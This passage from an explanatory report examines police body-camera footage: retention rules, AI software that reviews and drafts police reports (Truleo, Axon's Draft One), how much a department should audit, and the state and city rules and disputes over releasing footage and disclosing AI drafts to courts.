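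Other schedules leave more to the officer, whose label determines how long a video is kept. San Diego kept recordings labelled as accidental for one week, and its auditors recommended 60 days and a supervisor's check. Aurora, Colorado, kept test videos for 30 days, "default contact" videos for 61, and videos of complaints or force for 731, according to the City of Aurora's *Aurora Police Department Body Worn Camera Compliance*. It kept videos of major crimes for 99,999 days, about 274 years. If Ruiz had labelled the visit to the flat as a default contact under that schedule, the footage would have been deleted after two months, and anyone investigating Cole the following year would have had only the written report.

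### Letting software do the watching

Truleo's software transcribes body-camera recordings and rates how professionally officers behaved. Adams, McLean and Alpert (2026) tested this kind of review in two randomized trials with analysis plans registered in advance, reported in *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) identifies the agencies as the police department in Aurora and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. In Aurora, which was under a consent decree (a court-supervised agreement to reform), officers whose footage the software reviewed had significantly fewer encounters rated substandard. In Richland County, which had no outside oversight, deputies had more encounters with the highest rating. According to an early summary of the research, that number nearly doubled.

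The main weakness is that the ratings came from the software itself. Truleo gives credit for professionalism when an officer uses more than 25 words to explain something, and some officers told the researchers that they were deliberately trying to raise their scores. A driver who gets a proper explanation benefits regardless of the officer's motive, but a higher score doesn't prove that officers used less force or drew fewer complaints.

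A trial of the AI tool Truleo in two Arizona departments measured officers' ratings and use of force. Michael White, the criminologist who thinks troubled departments gain most from cameras, ran it with Aili Malm, according to *Can AI improve the use of police body worn cameras?* by Arnold Ventures, which funded the trial. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports the results after six months. Officers with Truleo earned more high ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction, the first of the two departments. When the researchers pooled both departments, the fall was significant in only some of their calculations and was sensitive to corrections for the number of outcomes tested.

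Departments have bought such software faster than anyone has checked it. Mustafa and Husain cite a system that two American departments used routinely on their camera audio without assessing its accuracy. The University of Michigan's *What can AI tell us about NYPD street stops?* describes researchers who did test their models, which distinguished lower-level street encounters from stops that legally require reasonable suspicion with 72% to 91% accuracy. The models make too many mistakes to be used for disciplining anyone, but they would be useful for deciding which recordings a person should watch first, as the researchers propose.

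Police unions have stopped several of these projects. In Seattle, union president Mike Solan complained that the department had used Truleo to spy on officers without telling them. By Solan's account, the chief ended the contract the same day. Less than two weeks before Solan learned of the software, a body camera had recorded an officer making light of a young woman's death in a conversation with Solan, according to Open Vallejo's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* (2023). Vallejo, California, also cancelled its project after union objections. In Philadelphia, a policy the union had pushed for barred supervisors from disciplining officers over anything found in spot checks.

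Solan told NPR that the union contract should cover the use of such software. Departments that compare AI drafts with finished reports should expect the same demand, because the comparison would reveal which officers sign drafts after barely reading them. They would do better to negotiate who sees the results, and whether they can lead to discipline, before the first comparison than after the results leak.

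### What Draft One did not store

Suppose Ruiz's finished report contains the sentence "Hale denied that Cole had hit her", and a sergeant wants to know where it came from. The recording would show who spoke, the first draft would show whether the software wrote the sentence, and a record of the edits would show what Ruiz changed. If the software was at fault, the sergeant would also need a list of the department's other AI-drafted reports to check them for the same mistake.

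In July 2025 EFF published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and public records from dozens of agencies. It found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. The text disappeared when the officer closed the window after copying it into the report. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed a setting, but contained none of the text. EFF also found no way to export a list of the officers who had used the tool or of the reports it had helped write, so a reviewer had to open the logs one officer or one report at a time.

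Axon had chosen not to store drafts. At a roundtable for police, its senior product manager for generative AI said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors' offices. A colleague added that an officer using a word processor would not have to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, has two authors, so the machine's version and the officer's could count as separate records.

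Axon's comparison to a word processor works for the officer's own rewriting. If Ruiz types "angry", deletes it and types "agitated", few people would want the discarded word. But a word processor can't attribute Cole's denial to Hale, and a discarded draft is the only direct evidence that the software did. Disclosure would burden prosecutors, who would have to read the drafts and hand some of them over. Axon spared them that work by discarding the drafts, which removed the evidence for everyone, including an officer wrongly accused of lying.

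Police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their AI-drafted reports because they lacked access to data that Axon already tracked. Axon's representative first told them that the product had no filter for such reports. The company then exported the data from its internal tracking, and later supplied code so that Frederick could export it. Palm Beach County instead searched for its AI disclosure text and found more than 3,000 AI-drafted reports from a period of about four months.

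### What it can store now

Axon added draft storage to Draft One in December 2025, shortly before California's duty to keep first drafts took effect. The May 2026 user guide covers it in a chapter headed "Original AI-generated draft retention report". The setting is off by default because Axon thinks departments should update their policies and retention schedules before they start storing drafts. That is a sensible starting point, but a department that isn't required to keep drafts may never turn the setting on. If it does so after a complaint, the drafts from before that day will be gone.

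| What a supervisor needs | What Draft One provides, as of May 2026 |
|---|---|
| First draft | A copy, if an administrator has turned retention on |
| Officer's edits | No copies of edited versions |
| Officer's typed or spoken notes | No copy, only a log entry that the officer supplied some |
| Recording and transcript | Access until the department deletes the recording |
| List of AI drafting | A usage report for chosen officers and dates |

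A sergeant can compare the first draft with the filed report to see what changed overall. But if the officer pasted the text into another company's records system and a supervisor then rewrote a paragraph there, the sergeant can't tell who made the changes unless that system keeps its own edit history.

Without the officer's typed notes, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the officer or the software added a detail. Suppose the first draft states that Cole smelled of alcohol, but the transcript doesn't mention a smell. Either Ruiz typed it on the details screen or the software made it up. The log records only that Ruiz supplied some notes, which could have been about the kitchen door. A department can prevent this problem by having officers dictate their additions on camera or by keeping a copy of what they type.

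An administrator can have Draft One delete each draft along with the recording it came from. With this option on, a draft from a "default contact" would be deleted after 61 days under Aurora's schedule, while the report would stay on file for years. Axon advises any department that keeps reports longer than footage to leave the option off and keep all drafts indefinitely. In Axon's own records system, redacting a narrative while partly sealing a case also deletes the original draft, so staff have to download it first.

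The log now records more than EFF described. Each request for a draft includes the incident type, the level of charge and whether the officer made an arrest. If an officer enters "felony", is blocked, and gets a draft a minute later by entering "misdemeanour", the log contains both attempts. A reviewer can also search for requests that have no matching signature. Some of these will come from drafts that officers discarded, but others may come from officers who copied up to half the draft before the signature box appeared. With a 2,500-character draft, that would put up to roughly 200 words into a report without any acknowledgement.

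The usage report only partly resolves EFF's complaint about the missing list. It covers requests for drafts, and a separate report gives the identification numbers of the recordings behind them. A department that files its reports in another company's system must still match each recording to its report, usually by case number. Atlanta's auditors found that officers had left the case number off 10% of their videos. At that rate, one AI draft in ten would be hard to trace to a report.

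### Edits that teach the software, and drafts that no log contains

Axon plans to compare drafts with finished reports itself. Its *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a feature that would learn each agency's preferred terms and formats from its officers' edits. A model, instructed to leave out personal information, would extract rules from each pair of draft and finished report, and a second pass would merge the rules into common themes. The software would keep only the rules that appear in more than 60% of an agency's pairs, and Axon could review them. It would delete its copies of the pairs within six hours. An agency could turn the feature off.

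The 60% threshold protects privacy, because names and addresses rarely recur. It also filters out the corrections a supervisor would most want to count. If officers fixed a wrongly attributed statement in one report in twenty, that pattern would never reach the rule list. A bad habit could also become a rule. If most officers in a department delete the sentence explaining that they offered a victim a support line, a model might treat the deletion as house style and stop writing the sentence. Later first drafts would then not show what officers used to remove. Axon limits the feature to style and formatting, but a model has to judge what counts as style. A department that adopts the feature should ask to read the rules.

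Draft One's logs do not record officers' use of other AI tools. Dowd (2026), a retired New Jersey police chief, warns in *Your officers are already using AI for reports* that some officers use general AI platforms to organise their notes, fix grammar or structure complex reports, whether or not their department has a policy. Dowd gives no figures for how common this is, and an officer who pastes notes into a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no record for the department to count.

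Dowd advises supervisors to look for writing that suddenly becomes flawless, stock phrases such as "the subject was evasive", and timelines that seem too tidy. These signs justify little more than asking a question. The experienced reviewers who rated 80 reports for Adams et al. could not pick out the AI-assisted ones better than chance. Dowd also suggests two stronger checks, asking the officer to describe the incident aloud and comparing the report with the footage. In Dowd's example, a polished report calls a driver nervous, while the body camera recorded shaking hands and glances at the centre console.

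Approving one logged tool gives officers less reason to use a chatbot. However, strict logging could lead them to use one anyway if they think the department stores their drafts to catch them out, which is another reason to settle the terms with the union first.

### How many reports to check

Suppose a department files 10,000 reports a year and drafts 1,000 of them with AI, and each AI-drafted report has a 2% chance of containing a serious error. Reviewers choose AI-drafted reports at random and compare each with its recording. The chance that none of *n* reports has a serious error is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 149 reports, where it is 0.049. Reviewers therefore need to check at least 149 reports to have a 95% chance of finding one with a serious error.

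The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they miss three in ten, the chance falls to 88%. A sample of this size is also better for discovering a problem than for measuring how common it is. The reviewers would find three bad reports on average, and three out of 149 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to nearly 6%.

Reviewers need a list of the AI-drafted reports to keep the review manageable. Without one, they would have to draw their sample from all 10,000 reports, and only about 15 of their 149 would involve AI. Their chance of finding one of the software's errors would drop to 26%, and getting back to 95% would take about 1,500 reports. At 45 minutes each, the work would increase from 112 hours to more than 1,100. A small sample of the unlisted reports is still worth taking, because only that sample could include chatbot text.

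The list must also let reviewers choose from it at random. In its *Audits of Body Worn Camera Footage* (2025), Salt Lake City reported that the police department's system could not pick a random recording from a given period, so the auditors used a random number generator to choose five cases for the month. Five is a common number, and New York sets it for its sergeants, but a sample of five AI-drafted reports would have less than a 10% chance of including one of the errors. At five a month, a reviewer would need two and a half years to reach 149. Atlanta planned to check 25 recordings from each of six zones every two weeks, or 150 in all. Comparing a report with its recording takes longer than checking when a camera went on, but a department that can do Atlanta's checks could probably manage 149 reports once a year.

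## Releasing footage and the disputes over it

A police department can check an AI-drafted report against the recording it is based on because the department has both. A defendant, a dead person's relatives or a reporter must first get a copy of the recording. Who decides whether to release it depends on why they want it and which state they are in.

### Four routes to a copy

| Route | Who uses it | Who decides |
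|---|---|---|
| Public records request | Anyone | The department's records staff, then a judge if the requester sues |
| Discovery | The other side in a court case | The prosecutor in a criminal case, with a judge settling disputes |
| Court order | Relatives, reporters, sometimes the police themselves | A judge |
| Voluntary release | The department or city that holds the footage | The police chief, the mayor or an oversight agency |

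A neighbour could file a public records request for Officer Ruiz's recording from Hale and Cole's flat, and the records staff would have to decide whether state law exempts footage from inside the home. If prosecutors charged Cole, the defence lawyer would normally get the recording through discovery, whatever the neighbour received. The chief could also publish it without a request, perhaps to answer a rumour about the visit.

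These routes vary a good deal by state. A ProPublica survey of release practices found that footage is confidential by default in Alabama, Kansas and South Carolina. Kansas lets a victim's family watch it within 20 days of asking but doesn't require the police to show anyone else. Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled that body camera footage was a public record, and legislators responded with a 2017 law that narrowed access. Requesters there must apply in person or by certified mail within 60 days of the incident, and police and prosecutors may withhold anything they regard as evidence in an investigation.

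Other cities have replaced the department's discretion with a deadline. Seattle's police policy calls for release within 72 hours of a "critical incident", such as a shooting or death. A city law in Akron, Ohio, allows a week. On June 27, 2022, Akron officers shot 25-year-old Jayland Walker 46 times in under ten seconds, and the city released video from eight officers under that law. A grand jury later decided against indicting the officers.

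### How often the public sees a killing

No national body tracks which cities release footage, so ProPublica's reporters built their own count, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Black Boxes*. They started with the 101 police killings that the research group Mapping Police Violence recorded for June 2022. They chose that month because enough time had passed for most investigations to end. They contacted the 131 agencies involved, in 34 states, and confirmed that body camera video existed for 79 of the deaths.

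More than a year later, the authorities or the victims' families had released video in 33 of the 79 cases, or 42%. Reporters from a national newsroom requested the video in the other 46. Agencies refused or never answered in 26 of those cases, asked for a fee in 14, and eventually released the video for free in six, which raised the total only to 39.

Even if June 2022 was typical, the usual release rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 53%, because one month is a small sample. The count is also generous because it treats an edited video as a release. In January 2022, police in Raleigh, North Carolina, killed Daniel Turcios after a traffic accident. They published an edited video to support their account that he was high on drugs and had threatened them with a knife. Public pressure led them to release the full video and a toxicology report, which showed something very different, according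 to Dawn Blagrove, a lawyer who helps families obtain footage.

In 14 of the June deaths, police released video because a policy or law required it. Eleven departments cited an open investigation as their reason for refusing to release video. That was also the reason in Savannah, Georgia, where an officer killed Saudi Arai Lee on June 24, 2022. Lee had told the officer about a permit to carry a gun, and Lee's uncle said witnesses saw Lee reaching for a wallet. More than a year later, neither the family nor the public had seen the video.

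### Chicago's thirteen months and sixty days

On October 20, 2014, a Chicago police officer, Jason Van Dyke, shot 17-year-old Laquan McDonald 16 times. Police said McDonald had lunged at officers with a knife. According to *Cycle of Misconduct*, a National Lawyers Guild article, a dashboard camera recorded the shooting, but the police refused to publish the video until a judge ordered them to 13 months later. PBS's *Chicago releases watchdog probe of Laquan McDonald shooting* reports that Mayor Rahm Emanuel fought the release in court and lost. The video contradicted the police account, and prosecutors charged Van Dyke with murder in the month of its release.

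Chicago had generally withheld recordings until investigations ended. In February 2016, Mayor Rahm Emanuel announced a 60-day limit on withholding them, which also covered investigations already open, DNAinfo (2016) reported. The city's first posting under the policy contained evidence from nearly 90 pending cases, according to ABA Journal's *City of Chicago makes videos and other evidence in police shootings available*.

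The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Compliance with the City of Chicago's Video Release Policy* (2020) describes a policy that applies when an officer fires a gun and hits or could have hit someone, or when a Taser or other force kills or gravely injures a person. The city must publish the video, the 911 calls, the radio traffic and the main police reports, so anyone can compare what officers wrote with what the cameras recorded. The injured person or relatives may watch the video first. A law enforcement agency may ask once for up to 30 more days before release, but it must list the items it wants withheld and give a reason from the state's records law, such as a threat to a fair trial.

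The Civilian Office of Police Accountability, a city agency separate from the police, publishes the material. Inspectors checked 122 incidents from the policy's first years and found that 33 had nothing online after 60 days. In 26 of those, staff had counted the 60 days from the wrong date, using the day the agency heard of the incident in 14 cases and the day an official decided that the policy applied in 12. The city's emergency communications office, which holds street camera video and 911 recordings, took more than 60 days to answer 201 of 352 requests for evidence.

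By 2023 the typical release took about 40 days. No release was late from 2019 to 2022, and one was late in 2023, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Follow-up Finds Improvements in Implementation of City's Video Release Policy* (2023). On-time postings may still be incomplete. The 2020 review counted an incident as late only if nothing was online, and the civilian office admitted then that many postings lacked video or audio.

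### New York's thirty days

New York Police Department policy requires the release of footage within 30 days of a critical incident, a stricter deadline than Chicago's. ProPublica counted 380 such incidents in the department's data since the policy began. The department had released video of 64 and met the deadline twice. A spokesperson cited privacy, local laws and department policies, but did not say which policies.

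New York's police department wrote the rule on releasing footage, holds the footage and decides each case. After one killing, the department publicly praised its officers' restraint and fought for years to keep the full video secret, according to the *Black Boxes* entry. Its own investigators had concluded that the man "was contained and posed no immediate threat of danger". In 2025 the city comptroller's auditors found that the department was also failing to meet its obligations under the state's public records law when people requested footage.

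The police have also been slow to share footage with the Civilian Complaint Review Board, the city agency that investigates complaints against officers and has to ask the department for video. Chicago's equivalent agency once filed paper forms for each recording, but a year after opening it got a login to the system that stores them. Shannon Hayes, the Chicago agency's chief of investigations, told ProPublica that the difference was "night and day". New York lawmakers have sought the same access for their board. Delays there can prevent discipline, because state law generally gives the department 18 months to bring disciplinary charges.

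California's Assembly Bill 748, a state law in force since July 2019, gives every police agency 45 days to release recordings of an officer shooting at someone or using force that kills or gravely injures someone. An agency may wait longer if release would substantially interfere with an investigation, but after a year it needs clear and convincing evidence of that. Requesters in California can sue over a missed deadline, whereas New York's 30-day deadline is only one the police department promised to meet.

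### A judge for every copy in North Carolina

North Carolina's 2016 law distinguishes between viewing a recording and getting a copy. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Law enforcement agency recordings*, footage is not a public record. An agency may show it to people who appear in it or their representatives, but only a court can order the release of a copy. The UNC School of Government's *May a Police Department Release its Own Body Worn Camera Footage* explains that even a police chief who wants to give local reporters a recording needs a judge's permission, though prosecutors are exempt from the requirement. The judge weighs eight standards, including a compelling public interest, harm to anyone's reputation or safety, and the needs of an investigation.

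Sheriff's deputies in Elizabeth City shot and killed Andrew Brown Jr. on April 21, 2021. News organisations petitioned for the recordings using a form from the state courts' administrative office. State law requires anyone outside the groups it lists to "file an action", and a judge dismissed the petition because the form was not an action. The Court of Appeals agreed, according to the North Carolina Press Association's *New procedure for requesting NC law enforcement recordings*. The public saw footage four weeks after the shooting, when the district attorney played some of it at a news conference to explain why the deputies would not face charges.

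Later that year legislators added a faster process for relatives, but not for the general public. A family can now submit a notarized form, which the agency must take to court within three business days, and a judge must rule within seven more. The judge may refuse, but if the reason is an investigation, the judge must reconsider within another 20 business days. A relative who records the footage while being shown it commits a misdemeanour, and passing on a copy is a felony.

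The law also slows defendants. Police in Mooresville arrested Charlotte Chemuti in 2023 for resisting an officer, then refused to comply with her subpoena for the footage. The state supreme court sided with the police by five votes to two, holding that a defendant must petition the Superior Court even when a lower court is hearing the case, according to Carolina Journal's *NC Supreme Court confirms process for defendants to seek police bodycam footage*. Justice Richard Dietz wrote that judges must still respect a defendant's constitutional right to evidence, so the practical change was one extra step, though in a minor case that step may take more effort than the defence can spare. Justice Allison Riggs, dissenting, called it an unnecessary hurdle for people whose low-level cases begin and end in the lower court.

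A slow procedure can also create reasons to refuse release. In the North Carolina Court of Appeals case *In re The McClatchy Co* (2022), which concerned another media petition, opponents of release had argued that the matter was no longer newsworthy. Alabama adopted North Carolina's law almost word for word in 2023.

### What a copy costs

Among the agencies that offered ProPublica footage for a fee, Lowndes County, Georgia, asked for $19 and Hillsborough County, Florida, asked for nearly $16,000. North Carolina requires a judge's approval to release a copy and limits the charge to the actual cost of making it.

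Ohio's governor signed a law in January 2025 that lets police charge for preparing video, up to $75 per hour of footage and $750 per request. At the maximum hourly rate, an hour of footage from each of eight officers would cost $600. Most families could raise that, though with difficulty, but a newsroom that paid the maximum for each of ProPublica's 46 requests would owe $34,500. Fees on that scale make it hard for outsiders to study patterns across many cases, which a single family can't do.

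The charge is not clearly excessive. Most agencies in the survey by Henry and colleagues estimated that redacting an hour of video takes one to four hours, or $40 to $160 of work at $40 an hour. But redaction protects the people in the video, so there is a good argument that agencies should pay for it as part of the cost of running cameras, as they do for storage.

### Federal agents in 2026

Immigration agents killed two American citizens in Minneapolis in January 2026. An Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer shot Renee Good in her car on January 7, and Border Patrol agents shot Alex Pretti during protests on January 24. An ICE agent also wounded a Venezuelan man, Julio Sosa-Celis. The federal government withheld its evidence, including agents' body camera video, from the county's chief prosecutor, Mary Moriarty, who was considering charges under state law. It handed the evidence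 over in July, after six months of talks and a lawsuit, according to Reuters' *Trump officials turn over withheld evidence in Renee Good, Alex Pretti killings* (2026). By then, Moriarty had charged the agent in the Sosa-Celis shooting with assault and falsely reporting a crime.

Prosecutors usually have the easiest access to footage because local police depend on them to take their cases. Federal agents don't depend on a county prosecutor, so Moriarty had to negotiate for access like any other outsider.

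The public waited longer than Moriarty for the Pretti video. In February the head of Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, told lawmakers that it would come out "when it's appropriate". It had not come out by August, according to the Associated Press' *ICE will release body camera video* (2026). Edwards and Wild (2026) reported in *Alex Pretti's family say they have no answers* that in October Pretti's parents accused the Justice Department of violating their rights under a federal victims' rights law.

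ICE has its own written release rule, set out in a February 2025 directive (ICE, 2025). After a death or serious injury on camera, a group of senior officials and lawyers reviews the video. If they find that publication is "in the best interests of the agency", ICE should generally publish within 72 hours. The director may withhold the video indefinitely in "specific and compelling circumstances", which the directive does not define. ICE must obscure the officers' faces, names and badge numbers.

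Christopher Schneider, a Canadian researcher who studies police cameras, told the Associated Press that ICE was "saying the quiet part out loud", since other agencies also publish what flatters them. ICE's acting director, David Venturella, replied that releasing footage is wrong when it could compromise investigations or privacy, and that the rule matches those of other federal agencies and complies with federal records law (Associated Press' *ICE takes issue with AP reporting on policy* (2026)). The directive does not make privacy or investigations the test for quick release, though both are ordinary reasons for caution and it leaves open release through records requests and litigation. The ACLU says that most police departments, by comparison, at least cite the public interest when they withhold footage.

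For much of the year, there was often no footage to dispute. In July, ICE officers killed a builder on the way to work in Houston and a 25-year-old motorist in Maine. No body camera recorded either shooting. Starting the day after the death in Maine, ICE spent $30.9 million on Axon equipment that month. According to CBS News' *Every ICE arrest team will now have an agent*, the Department of Homeland Security promised at least one camera for every arrest team. It then promised cameras for all field officers by the end of September.

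A court can obtain footage that an agency's press office would probably withhold. In December, a federal judge in Philadelphia ordered ICE to free a Mexican man who had lived in Pennsylvania for more than two decades, after the agency's own footage undermined its account of the arrest, according to Raw Story's *ICE story blown apart by bodycams* (2026). The court's access to the video did not depend on anyone deciding that showing it was in ICE's best interests.

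### Who the footage convicts

Prosecutors routinely use footage while the public waits for its release. *Body Worn Cameras and the Courts* (Merola, Lum and colleagues, 2016), a George Mason University study, surveyed a random sample of 1,005 state prosecutors' offices in the United States, and 321 replied. About 64% had at least one police agency in their area with cameras. Of those offices, 92.6% had used footage to prosecute a member of the public, and 8.3% had used it to prosecute a police officer.

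The second figure comes to about 17 offices. It doesn't prove that prosecutors spare the police, because prosecutors charge far more citizens than officers in any year, as Merola and colleagues point out. The survey asked only whether an office had ever used footage in this way, so an office with a thousand such cases against citizens counted the same as one with a single case. The survey also describes early 2016, when more than half of the offices with this evidence had worked with it for a year or less.

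The survey is better evidence of what prosecutors expected. Nearly 63% thought footage would help the prosecution more than the defence, and fewer than one in ten disagreed. About 62% expected more guilty pleas. But 54% expected to spend longer preparing cases, and 56% thought discovery would become more burdensome. Two-thirds feared that jurors would come to expect video and doubt an officer or witness when there was none.

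Footage can restrain prosecutors as well as help them. Harrington and Shaffer (2026), in *Learning About Police Bias*, surveyed 203 North Carolina prosecutors and linked their answers to 505,787 of their cases. Police departments in the state adopted cameras at different times between 2014 and 2019, so the researchers could compare cases with and without them. Cameras reduced disparities in incarceration by 14%, and little of that came from changes in arrests. The researchers attribute about a quarter of the effect to prosecutors learning how biased police accounts could be. A Cato Institute summary with the same title puts the fall in incarceration rates for Black people at 10.5%.

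The result depends on early and late adopters being similar in other ways, and the timing of adoption wasn't random. But it comes from a state where almost no footage reaches the public, so if it holds up, some of the benefit of cameras doesn't require public release, only a prosecutor or defence lawyer who watches the recording before relying on the written report. The benefit may also vary by crime. In one jurisdiction that the American Society of Criminology (2026) describes, footage changed prosecutors' decisions and case outcomes, but the effects depended on the type of offence.

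### The case for keeping footage private

Most police footage shows people on a bad day. Ruiz's video shows the inside of Hale's home, Hale's face when Ruiz asks about being hit, and the name of the support service. If the video were published, Cole could see what Hale pointed at while Cole was across the room, and a neighbour could post it. Blurring Hale's face would do little to hide Hale's identity, because anyone who knows the couple would recognise the flat and the voices.

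Civil liberties groups accept this argument. The ACLU wants footage of serious force released, except when it invades privacy and the public has little interest in seeing it. A rule like Chicago's also protects Hale, because it covers shootings and grave injuries but not a visit like Ruiz's. Cases are hard when both interests are strong. A video may show a person dying in a bedroom, in a mental health crisis, with a child watching. Families differ on whether they want such footage released. In Topeka, Kansas, police killed Christopher Kelley during a mental health crisis, and his relatives wanted the public to see the video after the city refused to release it.

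In the survey of prosecutors, 35% of offices were extremely concerned about removing sensitive details from videos, a larger share than for any other concern listed. The work of redaction is a weaker reason to withhold video of a killing than video of routine calls. If eight officers each had an hour of footage of a killing, redaction would take between eight and 32 hours at the rates in the survey by Henry and colleagues. That is less than a week's work for an event that may happen once in years. Redacting video of every traffic stop in a month could take much longer.

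**Fair trials.** Early release can hurt a defendant, including a police officer on trial. Jurors may have seen the video many times, perhaps with commentary. Witnesses may remember the video instead of the event, as officers did in the viewing experiments. Chicago's exception offers some evidence that the danger is seldom serious enough to justify delay. Of the 89 incidents that the city posted on time in the inspectors' first review, only two needed the 30-day extension, although prosecutors and police agencies could all ask for one. In one other case the city wrongly granted a second extension, probably because prosecutors needed time to agree on a protective order with the defence. A jury convicted Van Dyke of second-degree murder in 2018, almost three years after the video came out. The publicity did not prevent a trial, but the conviction doesn't rule out that it influenced the jurors.

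Small departments have a stronger complaint about deadlines. A force of eight may have one part-time clerk, no redaction software and no lawyer on staff, and its first shooting would bring requests from television stations across the region. A larger agency can take over the task, but that doesn't guarantee speed. After a police sergeant in Senatobia, Mississippi, killed one-year-old Kohen Wiley in a Walmart car park in June 2026, the state's Bureau of Investigation released the footage (ABC News, *Body-camera footage released in police shooting of Miss. 1-year-old Kohen Wiley*, 2026), but not until October (Williams, *Bodycam video shows police shooting that killed 1-year-old Mississippi toddler*, 2026).

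### Rules made before and after the first dispute

It seems reasonable to expect a city to release footage faster if it sets the rules before anyone has a stake in a particular video. Five places are documented well enough to allow a rough test of this.

| Place | Rule, and when it was made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Akron | City law, in force before Walker's death in 2022 | Video from eight officers within a week |
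| North Carolina | State law of 2016, five years before Brown's death | Courts dismissed the news organisations' petition |
| New York | Police policy, in force for all 380 incidents counted | 64 releases, two of them on time |
| Chicago | City policy of 2016, after the McDonald video | About 40 days, against 13 months for McDonald |
| Philadelphia | State law of 2017, after a court had made footage public | Two releases after at least 27 killings |

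These cases don't fit the expectation. Rules that predated the dispute produced both the fastest release in the table and some of the slowest, and the two later rules went in opposite directions. Public anger over one video pushed Chicago towards openness. In Pennsylvania, a court ruling in favour of access prompted legislators to write a law limiting it. In North Carolina, legislators revised the law after George Floyd's murder and Brown's death, but the state sheriffs' association blocked the broader release that reformers wanted.

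Akron and Chicago each have a fixed number of days set by a rule that the police department did not write and cannot waive. New York also sets a number of days, but no outside authority imposes it. North Carolina gives a judge authority over release but sets no date by which the public must see anything. ICE issued its directive before most of its officers had cameras, and the directive's 72-hour target applies only if the agency decides to publish.

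Five places are far too few to settle the question, and they are well known partly because their records are extreme. Cities that adopt strict deadlines may be those that would have released footage anyway. A better test would find out when each of the 131 agencies in ProPublica's survey made its rule and what it required, then compare the delays. It would also have to cover other months, since few departments in the survey had more than one killing in June 2022.

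Until then, a city writing a release rule for footage, or for the AI drafts it now stores, has more reason to copy the content of Chicago's policy than to rely on writing its rule early. The rule should also state the day from which the release deadline is counted, because uncertainty about that day caused 26 of Chicago's 33 late postings.

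## Disclosing AI use and drafts to courts and the public

People who want footage of an incident usually know it may exist because the officer was wearing a camera, but people reading a police report can't tell that software wrote the first draft unless the officer or department discloses it. Disclosing AI use doesn't guarantee access to that draft or the material behind it, and what a court does with the disclosure or those records is a separate question. Campbell, California, puts a notice on its AI-assisted reports, but state law exempts police reports from public records requests, so few people outside a case will read them.

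### Asking for a list

When Politico reporter Alfred Ng asked Frederick, Colorado, for its AI-drafted reports in August 2024, the town had to turn to Axon for a list of them. Axon's representative first suggested searching each officer's log, warning that this was "not going to be graceful", and later exported the list. In an email that EFF obtained, a Frederick administrator told Axon, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them."

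For a time, Frederick did not know which of its official records Axon's software had helped to write, although Axon did. Public records laws apply to the police department but, as Stanley points out, not to a private company like Axon, so a reporter could not have used them to get the list from Axon. Lafayette, Indiana, had no list to work from and closed EFF's request.

Palm Beach County, Florida, used its disclosure line to find its more than 3,000 reports. Readers also learn from the line that the officer generated the report "from a digital recording using Draft One", which identifies both the software and its source material. Police in Lake Havasu City, Arizona, also require a disclosure and found large numbers of reports. Although the agencies could find the reports, EFF cut its request to ten after seeing the estimated fees, and the agencies blacked out parts of what they sent.

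Ten reports are enough to show how the drafts read, but too few to show how often they contain serious errors. Even if none of the ten had any, the true rate could be as high as 26%. A reader who has the reports without the recordings also has little to check them against.

If a department doesn't label its reports, a requester can ask for the software's logs. EFF asked some agencies for the logs of their ten most recently active users, and others for the logs of the first users who came up when a clerk typed M, J or S. Monroe County, New York, sent records that didn't mention Draft One. Axon has since added a usage report covering chosen officers and dates, so departments have less justification for saying they cannot list their AI drafting.

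EFF learned from the Frederick police department's emails that a software bug had at least three times let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts. Axon had told the department about the bug, but nothing in a finished report would have alerted a defendant to it.

### "Generative suspicion"

The law professor Andrew Ferguson has made the fullest argument for why courts should care who chose a report's words. He calls the problem "generative suspicion". In *Generative Suspicion*, a guide for defence lawyers, Resch explains the term as algorithmic logic replacing verified evidence in accounts of probable cause, the factual basis that American police need for an arrest.

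The argument starts from how much of a criminal case depends on the police report. Prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers rely on it for the charge, any decision to jail the defendant before trial, and the plea bargain. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so in most cases no lawyer questions the officer under oath. Stanley, citing Ferguson's article, notes that in minor cases the report is often the only account besides the defendant's.

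If software chose the words, the lawyer can't question their author, even at trial. Officer Ruiz can testify about what happened in Hale and Cole's flat, but can't explain why a model wrote "denied" where a person might have written "did not answer". According to Mary Fan's review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Ferguson also worries that details predicted by the software could hide a lack of probable cause.

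Small differences in wording can decide whether a search was legal. *AI-Generated Police Reports* (Green, 2025), a brief for a network of reform-minded elected prosecutors, gives the example of a car owner who refuses a search while a passenger urges the owner to allow it. If the software attributes the passenger's words to the owner, a court may conclude that the owner agreed. Errors can also help the defendant. An officer who sees drugs on top of a glove compartment can lawfully seize them, but if the draft puts the drugs inside, a judge could exclude them from evidence.

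Ferguson also argues that paperwork discourages unnecessary arrests, and that making it easier removes a check on police power. This is the weakest part of the case so far, because officers in Manchester's trial saved no measurable time. The argument will become stronger if a later product does save time.

### The officer signs, and the camera was running

Police departments reply that an officer still signs the report and can still testify, so nothing important has changed. The signature makes one person responsible for every sentence, whoever wrote it, and a lawyer can question Ruiz about any of them at trial. But few cases reach trial. This safeguard also depends on the officer remembering events independently of the report, and Green points out that officers often reread their reports to remember a case that comes to trial months or years later. Ruiz might then repeat the software's sentence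 on the witness stand and believe it.

Fan raises a different objection, that officers copied and pasted stock phrases long before AI. The person who wrote a department's template for drunk-driving arrests does not come to court either. So not every older report was a personal account. But a lawyer who has read fifty similar reports will recognise a stock sentence and discount it. An AI draft fits its wording to the facts of one incident, so it looks like something the officer noticed.

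The strongest reply is that the footage still exists, so a lawyer can play it and hear who spoke. Before cameras, a defendant who disputed an officer's account often had only their own word. But footage helps only if someone obtains and watches it, and if it covers the disputed moment. In North Carolina, prosecutors' case outcomes became less unequal after police began using cameras, which suggests that footage can correct written accounts when someone with power over a case sees it.

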